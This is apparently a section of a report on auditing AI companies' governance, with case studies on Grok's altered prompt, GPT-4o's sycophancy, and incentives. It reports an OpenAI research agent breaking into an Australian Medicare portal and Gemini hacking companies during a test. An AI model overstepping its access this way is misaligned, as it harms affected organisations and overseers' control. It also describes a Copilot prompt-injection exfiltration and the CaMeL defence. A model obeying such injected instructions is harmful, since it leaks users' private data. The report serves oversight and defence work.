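Auditors can use each kind of source to check the others. An interviewee might explain that the team skips a documented step when a launch is close, and auditors could then use the logs to see how often. Wider access also carries risks. According to the paper, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review of Capital One's cloud storage and later used it to reach sensitive banking data. The paper suggests recording which files reviewers open and letting them read the most sensitive ones only in a secure room.

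The reviewer then has to decide what counts as compliance. The easiest method is to grade each promise as written, either as pass or fail or on a scale. This works badly for vague promises. In its framework, for instance, Anthropic said it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, so it would comply whether or not it consulted anyone.

A more exact method is to break each promise into controls that a reviewer can test. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) accurate after release. Their sample controls include naming two staff members to monitor it, reviewing possible threats every quarter and meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random set of controls and reports any deviations. A company could pass every test and still have an inaccurate safety case, so the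 reviewer also has to assess whether the controls achieve their objective.

Auditors can also grade how mature a process is. In the paper's example, a company that promises to forecast dangerous capabilities is at level one if it does little or no forecasting. It reaches level three, a common target, when it forecasts consistently and managers use the forecasts in their decisions. Level five requires forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters. According to the paper, this method is likely to go beyond a compliance review, because compliance requires only a single passing level.

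The last choice is what to disclose. A company can say nothing, announce that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with the fixes it plans. Secrecy may make employees more candid, but it gives outsiders no assurance. A bare announcement gives them very little, although nuclear power plants make similar announcements after confidential peer reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary and share the details privately with governments and major customers. It helps if the reviewer writes the summary, because the company has a reason to leave out bad news.

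The paper also describes a "minimalist" review, in which an accounting firm reads structural sources, grades the framework as written and lets the company announce that a review occurred. Homewood and colleagues think this is feasible as a first attempt. However, it would be a poor basis for trust, because the reviewer would see what the company intends to do but very little of what it does. The paper's evidence for the benefits of reviews comes mostly from other industries, and includes research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit.

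### AstraZeneca's audit of its own AI governance

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) provides some direct evidence of what a governance audit of AI is like in practice. Mökander and Floridi followed the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for twelve months as it prepared for and underwent one. They attended meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

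AstraZeneca published principles for ethical data and AI in November 2020, covering privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and human oversight. In the last quarter of 2021, an outside professional services firm audited the company against them. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance and then examined selected projects in depth, using interviews and documents. They did not test any AI system or inspect its code or data. Even so, the audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, equivalent to three or four people working full time.

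Deciding what to audit was difficult because AstraZeneca had no complete inventory of its AI systems. This was partly because staff disagreed about what counted as AI. One manager insisted that the team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. The company responded by listing examples of what its rules did and did not cover. The rules applied to an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not to a routine statistical test. Without an inventory, however, the auditors relied on the business to choose projects for them, so their findings cannot be generalized to the whole company in the way that findings from a random sample could.

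AstraZeneca's business areas worked independently, and their staff understood risk differently. Researchers thought of harm to patients and their privacy, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. The company had spent over six months developing its principles and another year spreading them, yet when the auditors arrived, staff in some parts of the company had not heard of the document explaining them.

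The principles called for robust and inclusive datasets, so the auditors asked how teams had collected and cleaned their training data. This was harder to check for systems bought from suppliers, because neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see how the data had been collected and cleaned. One employee had asked a partner for the data without success. Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical criteria to purchasing procedures, and warn that a company with strict rules only for its own systems may end up outsourcing its riskiest projects.

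The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up ways to show that they followed them. Some interviewees worried that preparing for the audit was replacing its purpose. Mökander and Floridi conclude that this kind of audit can verify claims about a company's quality management, but not claims about the effects of systems that learn and change over time.

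The study is good evidence about the difficulties and cost of such an audit, but much weaker evidence about its benefits, because the researchers did not measure whether any AI system behaved better afterwards. It covers one company, and the paper discloses that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship through the University of Oxford.

### The unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt

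On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. Somebody had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day, xAI said publicly on 15 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

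xAI therefore had a control that could be bypassed, though the company did not say how. An employee may have been able to edit the live prompt directly, or the review system may have had an unmonitored emergency route. An auditor could have found either weakness beforehand by listing the accounts with permission to change the prompt and trying to make an unapproved change in a test copy. Reading a sample of past approvals would probably have revealed nothing, since a change that avoids review may leave no approval record.

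xAI also had a warning in February 2025, when users discovered that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, said an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation, and xAI reversed it. An auditor reviewing corrective action in March or April would have asked what now prevented another employee from doing the same. The events of May suggest that any safeguards were inadequate.

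After the May incident xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and monitor the bot's answers around the clock. Outsiders can compare the published prompts with the bot's behaviour, but this is useful only if the published prompts are the live ones. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, which xAI attributed to an upstream code update that had been live for 16 hours. A control over prompts is too narrow if other code can add instructions to them. The auditor should define a "change" as anything that can alter the product's answers, whichever file it is in.

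### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

The failure at OpenAI was different because, by the company's account, staff carried out the release process. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the problem and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

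OpenAI published a detailed explanation on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

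Before release, the update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against the favourable results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

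A compliance review might well have passed this release, since the planned tests took place and the results were good. An adequacy review would have been more likely to catch the problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. An auditor who matched each instruction in the Model Spec to a release test would have found that this one had no test. The auditor could also have asked what happens when expert testers and user ratings disagree, and found that no rule let the testers' concerns block a release.

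This is easier to see in hindsight. A long specification has many instructions, and an auditor in early April might have reported twenty missing tests without knowing which would matter first. Still, the update used user ratings as a new training signal, which was a reason to put sycophancy near the top of the list. A governance audit could have found the missing test, but someone would have had to query the updated model to learn how sycophantic it was.

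OpenAI said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good, and add evaluations for sycophancy. These promises are easy to audit, because each later release should have a sycophancy result and a recorded decision about behaviour. Some of this evidence is public, such as the sycophancy measurements in OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5.

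Both accounts come from the companies responsible rather than from independent investigators. OpenAI's account is more useful to an auditor because it describes the evidence people had and the decision they made. xAI's leaves out who changed the prompt and how they got past the review.

### Do audits of procedure reward paperwork?

Critics of procedural audits object that companies will learn to produce documents instead of safe products. A large company can pass by hiring people to write policies, while a small one with careful engineers can fail because it keeps poor records. Audits may also take effort away from the work, as some AstraZeneca employees feared. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, rank keeping it from becoming a "checkbox exercise" among the field's most urgent challenges.

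The objection is right about an auditor who only reads policies. That auditor would have found a review process at xAI and release tests at OpenAI, and might have praised both companies shortly before those checks failed. Homewood and colleagues add that employees may temporarily change how they work when they know a review is due, or move sensitive discussions to channels that reviewers cannot see.

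Some evidence is harder to produce for show. Records that software creates during the work, and that staff cannot edit, are more convincing than a policy written the month before the audit. Auditors can arrive unannounced, choose their own samples and rerun a test. They can also look for times when following a procedure held the company back, such as by delaying a launch or ruling out a dataset. If reviewers approved all 4,000 prompt changes in a year, most of them within seconds, the requirement for two approvals is probably a formality.

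AstraZeneca's auditors asked developers to explain how they had built a system and why, instead of using yes-or-no checklists. One auditor told the researchers that the richest information came from listening to the answers and following up. This approach takes skill and makes results harder to compare between companies, which is one reason checklists remain popular.

Poor paperwork is also a problem even if the product is safe. A careful team without records cannot show which version it tested, and its successors will not know why it rejected a dataset. The auditor should report that the evidence is missing and leave open whether the product is safe.

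## Auditing roles, responsibilities and incentives

A procedure works only if somebody has the job of carrying it out, the authority to do so and no strong reason to skip it. Some expert testers had doubts about the over-agreeable version of GPT-4o before OpenAI released it, but no rule provided for delaying the launch because of them. An auditor examining roles and incentives would ask who could have delayed the launch and what that person stood to lose by doing so.

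### Who does what

The auditor picks one risk and maps who holds each role in managing it. An organisation chart shows who reports to whom but rarely who decides, so the auditor also uses committee charters, system permissions and interviews. The auditor then compares the map with what people did in recent cases.

| Role | Evidence that somebody holds it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the risk | A named person with a budget and the power to change the product | An owner who has to ask the product lead for every change |
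| Tests | The tester's reporting line, and who sets the tester's pay | A tester who reports to the product lead |
| Approves | Signed decisions, with the papers the approver read | An approver who receives the papers an hour before launch |
| May stop a release | A written power, and a case in which somebody used it | A power that requires the consent of the person who wants to launch |
| Hears of an incident | Contact lists, duty rotas and timestamps | Warnings that go to a shared inbox nobody owns |
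| Checks all of the above | Reports that reach the board without management's edits | A checker who helped to design the process |

Auditors can easily miss that the person responsible for a risk lacks authority over it, because the chart of responsibilities looks complete. Suppose a company makes one manager responsible for fraud committed with its chatbot, while the product team controls the filter settings. When fraud rises, the manager can recommend changes but not make them. An auditor can discover this by asking which changes the manager last requested and who decided on them. Illinois's rule on empowered senior staff and the White House accord's board committees address this weakness.

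The power to stop a release is hard to assess if nobody has used it. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented cases in which the safety framework halted or materially changed a decision, and for releases that went ahead although the minutes recorded unresolved safety concerns. The auditor can also ask several employees how they would stop a launch that evening, and if each names a different person, the company hasn't in practice given anyone that power.

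The map of responsibilities may have to include business partners. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4, without prior approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it. An auditor who read only OpenAI's own release approvals would have had no reason to notice the tests.

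### The three lines model

Most listed companies, especially in finance, organise these roles using the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. Management and its teams make the product and are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance specialists support, monitor and challenge them. Internal auditors examine the work of both groups and report to the board. Outside auditors and regulators add a further check.

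At an AI developer, the research and product teams belong to management, and the legal, compliance and central risk staff to the risk and compliance functions. Safety teams are harder to place. A team that builds a misuse filter counts as management for that filter, even if it is called a safety team, so someone else has to challenge its claims about how well the filter works.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains why a board needs the third group. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and a chief audit executive, who is independent of management, reports how far the board can trust that account. For example, the risk officer might say that a model poses little danger of cyberattacks, and the audit executive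 might add that nobody tested it on attacks lasting longer than an hour.

The model has critics, and many companies implement it badly. When responsibilities are unclear, two teams may check the same thing and leave something else unchecked. A board can also receive so many separate reports that its members stop reading them closely.

### The case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett proposes that the developers of the most capable models set up an internal audit function, a permanent team that reports directly to the board. People who evaluate a model often work alongside those who built it, and both want to release it. Internal auditors could sit in on discussions of the evaluation results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also check whether staff follow the safety framework in substance, since a pause in development would be very costly and everyone involved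 has a reason to conclude that it is unnecessary.

The team would also keep directors better informed. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and reinstated him within days. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that his conduct did not require it. Schuett uses the episode to show how much can depend on what a board knows, but concedes that it is hard to say what internal audit would have changed.

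Finally, internal auditors could hear from employees who fear their own managers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous could tell the auditors without making sensitive information public, and the auditors could take the matter to the board.

Schuett also lists drawbacks of internal audit: it slows decisions, senior managers find informal ways to influence it, and few people know both auditing and AI. The evidence of benefit comes from studies of other industries, which link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may be more likely to invest in good auditors, so these studies do not show how much a badly run AI developer would gain.

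When Schuett revised the paper in 2024, no leading developer seemed to have an internal audit function, judging by public information. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about these companies' governance as a whole. They recommend an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists but can restrict the most secret material to employees. Engineers who move into the audit team should not audit controls they recently helped design.

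Gomez and colleagues consider a yearly audit adequate for most governance matters, with rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, such as a release without the required safety approval. They also warn that governance can look sound while the technology fails. In 2017 attackers stole the personal data of about 148 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a known software flaw. Security staff had emailed more than 400 people telling them to fix the flaw within 48 hours, but no one person was responsible for the system that the attackers used, and nobody repaired it. A congressional committee blamed, among other things, a lack of clear lines of authority.

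### Tracing one release decision

An auditor can check all the assigned roles and responsibilities by tracing one model release from the test results to the signed approval. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 20% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and the developer released a model last April without those safeguards.

The auditor starts with the log of the test run, in which the model solved 23 of 100 tasks. The tester also reported a score of 23%. Four days later, however, the product team reported 19%, below the threshold, in its memo to the release committee. Before that memo, the product lead had removed five tasks as faulty, all of which the model had solved. That left 18 solved tasks out of 95, or 18.9%.

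Test sets contain faulty tasks, so the removal may have been justified. The auditor asks who proposed it, who agreed to it, and whether anybody looked for faults among the 77 tasks the model had failed, and learns that nobody had. An outside specialist applies the same standard to those tasks and finds twelve faulty ones. With those also removed, the score is 18 out of 83, or 21.7%, so the model should have had the extra safeguards.

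The committee's chair signed the approval on 2 April. Access logs show that the chair opened the memo but not the tester's report. The committee's charter allowed the chair to refuse, but two weeks before the test the company had sent invitations to a launch event on 3 April. In an interview, the tester says that she objected to the removal in a message to the product lead, who also writes her performance review. She could reach the committee only through him.

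The auditor can report that the committee decided without the original score and that the tester had no independent way to reach the committee, but none of this proves bad faith. To fix these problems, testers should send their results straight to the committee, and somebody outside the product team should approve any change made to a test after the results are in.

The auditor should also start from worrying test results and follow them forward. Otherwise the audit will miss results that never reached a decision.

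### The Medicare portal and the duty to notify

The responsibility that companies most often leave vague is telling outsiders about an incident. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

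OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company told Services Australia, which runs the portal, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff found the email about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

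These dates let an auditor separate two delays. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, which raises questions about monitoring. At least another 29 days passed before it told anyone in Australia, which raises questions about roles. An auditor would ask who at OpenAI had the authority to notify an affected organisation, and whether that person could act before the internal investigation was complete. The auditor would also ask whether anyone outside the team that ran the agent decided how serious the matter was, when the board heard of it, and whether the company kept a list of government contacts and had ever tested it.

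The auditor would also ask which event starts the notification period. A 72-hour deadline means little unless the rule defines whether the hours run from the breach, the first suspicion or confirmation. A company that counts from confirmation can delay notification by investigating slowly.

The law might not have supplied a criterion for reporting the break-in. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will shorten the normal deadline to 72 hours. But all three states define such incidents narrowly, and according to the paper, no AI breakout so far has clearly qualified. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without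 undue delay, but it is disputed whether its definition covers this kind of break-in. If California's 15-day deadline had applied from 12 August, it would have passed two weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

A compliance review might therefore have found no broken rule, while an adequacy review would have found a weak process. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) judged the process weak. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also faults the government, whose procedures were designed for malicious attacks and did not bring the wider implications to senior officials early enough. A duty to notify is effective only if the recipient knows how to act on the notification.

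OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and said it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers the following week (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026). In November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines, but accepting it created no new duty (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

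Like OpenAI, Google was slow. Fischer and Presta write that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google took nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. An auditor could calculate the same intervals for every incident in a company's register. If the long delays always fall between discovery and disclosure, better monitoring will not shorten them.

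### How to find evidence of incentives

An organisation's incentive structure is the set of rewards, penalties and pressures that make some choices more attractive than others to its staff. Incentives are partly psychological, but most of them leave records.

#### Pay and promotion

The auditor reads bonus formulas and promotion criteria and checks how managers applied them. A company may list safety among its criteria and still promote only people who launched products. The auditor can look for employees who delayed a launch and see what happened at their next review. There will seldom be enough such cases for statistics, so the auditor has to read each one and ask the managers to explain it. Shares also matter, because if everyone on a release committee holds stock that will gain value from a successful launch, a separate bonus for caution may have little effect.

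#### Launch deadlines

Managers put pressure on testers when they set a deadline before knowing how long the tests will take. The auditor compares the planned testing time with the actual time, and the date of the launch announcement with the date of the final results. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful. An auditor could use calendars and test logs to establish how much time the testers had, but whether that was enough is a technical judgement.

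#### Staff and computing power

Promises of computing power look easy to audit, because companies measure it anyway. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month and wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

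An auditor would first have needed to settle what the promise meant. Suppose the company's total computing power doubles every year. If safety work gets a fifth of the 2023 amount in each of the four years, its share of the total falls from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. If the promise is instead a fifth of one year's supply, spread evenly over the four years, the share falls from 5% to about 0.6%. Both schedules are consistent with an announcement of "20%". An auditable promise states the unit, the total and the amount due each quarter, which the auditor then compares with the scheduling software's records. Those records should also show whether the safety team got computing time when it needed it or only when the machines were otherwise idle.

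#### Exit agreements

An exit agreement can stop the people who know most about a company from talking about it. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth far more than their savings. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

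Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. *Vox* then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Because the company is private, shares were of little use to people it could exclude from the sales it organised. In June it changed its rules to let current and former staff take part on equal terms, according to CNBC. In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. California has since barred large developers from preventing or punishing certain disclosures by staff who work on severe risks.

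Altman's reply shows why an auditor should read the contracts rather than rely on interviews with executives. The auditor would sample agreements from before and after the change, confirm that every former employee received the release, and look for the same restriction in other documents, such as share plans and settlement terms. The power could have done harm even though OpenAI had never used it, because employees who kept quiet for fear of losing their shares would have given the company no reason to take them.

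#### Treatment of people who report problems

The auditor lists people who raised concerns over the past few years and compares their later pay, duties and performance ratings with those of colleagues in similar jobs. Individual cases are often disputed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said that a memo he sent to the board about weak security had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the security concerns had led to it. An auditor with access to his personnel file could check when managers first discussed dismissing him and what reasons they gave at the time.

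The number of reports to a hotline is hard to interpret, because a lack of calls may mean that there are no problems or that nobody trusts the hotline. An anonymous survey of whether employees have seen something they chose not to report can help distinguish the two.

### What outside ratings can add

Outsiders rate developers' governance without seeing most of these records. The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. The institute collects public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and independent experts then grade the companies in six domains. The governance domain includes company structure and whistleblower protection.

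In the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six domains, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. The news agency AFP, in Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), stresses that the industry as a whole did poorly on existential threats. In the December 2025 edition, the highest grade was a C+, which Anthropic and OpenAI each received. Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received a D or D−.

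The index puts pressure on companies to publish their policies. In July 2025, it reported that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, though other companies could quickly publish theirs. But a grade based on documents rewards a policy's design and doesn't show whether managers have broken the policy. OpenAI would have looked better in early 2024, before outsiders knew what its exit agreements contained, than it did in June of that year.

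### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo is a well-documented case of incentives undermining controls. Its employees opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised, and in September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. The independent directors on its board commissioned an investigation, which included 100 interviews and a search of millions of documents, and published the report in April 2017.

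They traced the misconduct to sales targets in the retail division. Managers ranked branches and employees by sales, and pay and promotion depended on the results. Some regional leaders called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Misconduct rose as the targets became harder to reach. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people over five years for sales violations, but its leaders treated the violations as individual wrongdoing and kept the sales model.

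At Wells Fargo, the retail division's risk officer reported to the head of the division, who resisted scrutiny from outside the division. The internal auditors generally judged the controls for catching violations to be effective, and did not consider it their job to ask why so many employees were committing violations. The board did not learn how many employees had been dismissed in total until the settlement became public.

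Before 2016, an auditor could have found much of this in the bank's own data, which included the targets, the share of branches that met them, the dismissals and the number of new accounts into which customers never deposited money. An auditor of an AI developer could likewise compare launch targets with the number of tests that teams postponed or waived. The report is limited as evidence because the directors commissioned an inquiry into a failure that happened under their own supervision, and because a single case cannot show how often demanding targets lead to misconduct.

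### Can anyone audit a culture?

Wells Fargo's leaders professed good values, as most companies' leaders do. Many people conclude that culture cannot be audited. It has no agreed unit of measurement, employees give the answers they think their managers want, and people behave better when watched. Two auditors could form opposite impressions of the same company.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, hired organisational psychologists to examine how the leaders of banks and insurers make decisions. Its book *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015) describes how supervisors read minutes and other documents, send out questionnaires, interview people at several levels and sit in on board meetings. They start with observable behaviour, such as who speaks and whether anyone contradicts the chief executive, then look for the group dynamics and shared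 beliefs behind it. They discuss their findings with the institution.

This approach partly answers the objection. An auditor can report that nobody mentioned the main concern in the tester's report in eight of ten release meetings without measuring the whole culture, and another auditor could check that count against the same minutes and reports. Observation does change behaviour, but directors who have worked together for years find it hard to hide their habits for several meetings, and the minutes of earlier meetings are already on file.

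Auditors can identify a pattern of behaviour with more certainty than they can explain it. Directors may be silent because they are afraid, because they agree, or because they settled the matter beforehand. An auditor can therefore report specific behaviour with some confidence, but should not certify that a company has a good safety culture. The Dutch book relies mainly on cases from the supervisors' own work, so it is better evidence that such examinations are feasible than that they prevent failures.

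### The auditor's own incentives

Everything in this section applies to auditors too, as Arthur Andersen's dependence on Enron's fees showed. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured the effects of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, and of ending that arrangement.

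The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution every year, and each factory hired and paid its own. Researchers worked with the state's regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers also repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements, usually soon after the original visit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

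Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

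Factories in the reformed system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reductions. Because the researchers assigned factories to the two groups at random, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of internal audit. But they introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without central payment or repeated measurements. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

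Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers, to work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and to observe waiting periods when moving between audit firms and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for a body modeled on the PCAOB that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

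The Gujarat reforms would be harder to apply to AI. Random assignment needs a pool of qualified and interchangeable auditors, and only a handful of organisations can examine the most capable models. Repeating a measurement of chimney emissions is also simpler than repeating a governance audit. A second team can rerun a sample of a model's tests, but a release committee that has already been interviewed may answer differently the second time. The second team could instead read the same minutes and contracts without knowing the original auditor's conclusions, and a regulator could then compare the two reports.

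## Auditing architecture and specification, in models and in applications

An auditor who knows how a company approves its systems still has to find out what the company built. A technology audit usually starts with the system's architecture (its parts and how they connect) and its specification.

### What an architecture review covers

AI products today contain a model and a lot of ordinary software. Suppose a travel company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up their bookings and pays refunds. An architecture review of this product would cover at least seven components.

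| Component | What it does | What an auditor can learn from the design |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes answers and decides when to use a tool | Which version runs, and on whose computers |
| Router | Sends easy questions to a cheaper model | Which models can answer, and whether each passed the release tests |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | What the live wording covers and leaves out |
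| Filters | Block dangerous requests or answers | Which text each filter checks, and at what point |
| Retrieval | Searches documents and adds passages to the prompt | Which documents the search can return to which customer |
| Memory | Keeps notes from earlier conversations | What it stores, for how long, and who else could see it |
| Tools and permissions | Look up bookings, send emails, pay refunds | What each tool may read or change, and up to what limit |

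Any of these parts can change what customers experience while the model stays the same. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a fault in its router made the product seem much less capable for part of the day, according to Sam Altman. An auditor who had tested only the strongest model would have gotten an accurate result for that model, but many users were not reaching it.

An auditor can learn from the design which data a component can reach by following permissions from one component to the next. If the assistant can call the booking tool, and the booking tool can read passport records, the assistant may be able to obtain passport numbers even though nobody meant to give it access. Retrieval often has a similar weakness. If the search runs under a company account that can open every file, one customer's question may bring up a passage from another customer's complaint. It is safer to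 run the search with the permissions of the person asking.

A filter that checks only the final answer can't stop a refund, because the assistant issues the refund before it writes the answer. The company needs a check between the model's request to use the payment tool and the payment itself.

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. An outsider could send an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a question, retrieval could pick up that email, and the model could follow the instructions and put private data in a web address that the user's browser loaded automatically, without a click. Microsoft repaired the flaw and said it had affected no customers. An architecture reviewer can check any product for the same combination of text from strangers, access to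 private data, and a way to send data out.

Auditors also need to distinguish restrictions that software enforces from those that the model is only told to follow. The travel company could set a £200 limit on refunds in either the system prompt or the payment software. If the limit is in the payment software, the auditor can read the code and conclude that no single refund will exceed £200, whatever the model does. If it is only in the prompt, the auditor knows what the company told the model to do but has to test whether the model does it.

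Some designs move more of the restrictions into software. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, in which one model writes a plan from the user's request before any outside text can influence it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. CaMeL can stop a malicious email from redirecting a payment, but not from making a summary of that email false.

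An architecture diagram is only the developer's description of the system, so the auditor compares it with the live configuration and the list of active credentials. The auditor can also plant a harmless dummy record and follow one request for it through the logs. Even a correct review goes out of date as the configuration changes.

### What an auditor can learn from a model's weights

Mökander and colleagues contrast language models with older AI systems based on explicit rules. An auditor can read the source code of a rule-based system to see how it reaches a decision. The code that runs a neural network reveals much less, because two models with identical code and architecture can behave quite differently if their weights differ. An auditor can hash the weights to confirm that the live model is the one the developer tested, but can't find a rule about refunds by reading billions of unlabelled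 numbers. Mökander and colleagues therefore say model auditors should ask how the developer designed the model, what data the developer used and how the model performs on benchmarks.

#### Formal verification

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. It works for some small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had five inputs, such as distance and speed, and 300 artificial neurons. They proved that one network would advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft was near and approaching from the left, with these conditions defined by exact numerical limits.

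A chatbot is much harder to verify, mainly because the property to be proved has to be stated mathematically, and there is no agreed formula for "gives no dangerous medical advice". The number of possible inputs is also a difficulty. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of just twenty fragments. Verification software can analyze many inputs at once, so this number does not by itself rule out a proof.

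The software around a model is a better candidate for formal verification than the model itself, because properties such as "no payment without a check" are easier to define. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies AI capabilities, says language models are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale. Auditors may therefore be able to ask for proofs about permissions and filters, which would once have been too expensive to produce.

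A proof still covers only the property that somebody wrote down. A verified limit of £200 per refund would allow fifty refunds of £199 to the same customer. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) evaluates how well AI systems write formal specifications. It checks whether a specification is formally valid and, separately, whether it describes adequate behaviour, using the user's original request as part of the evidence. It also records timeouts and missing files separately from failures. An auditor should do the same, because an unfinished proof is not evidence that the property is false.

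#### Interpretability

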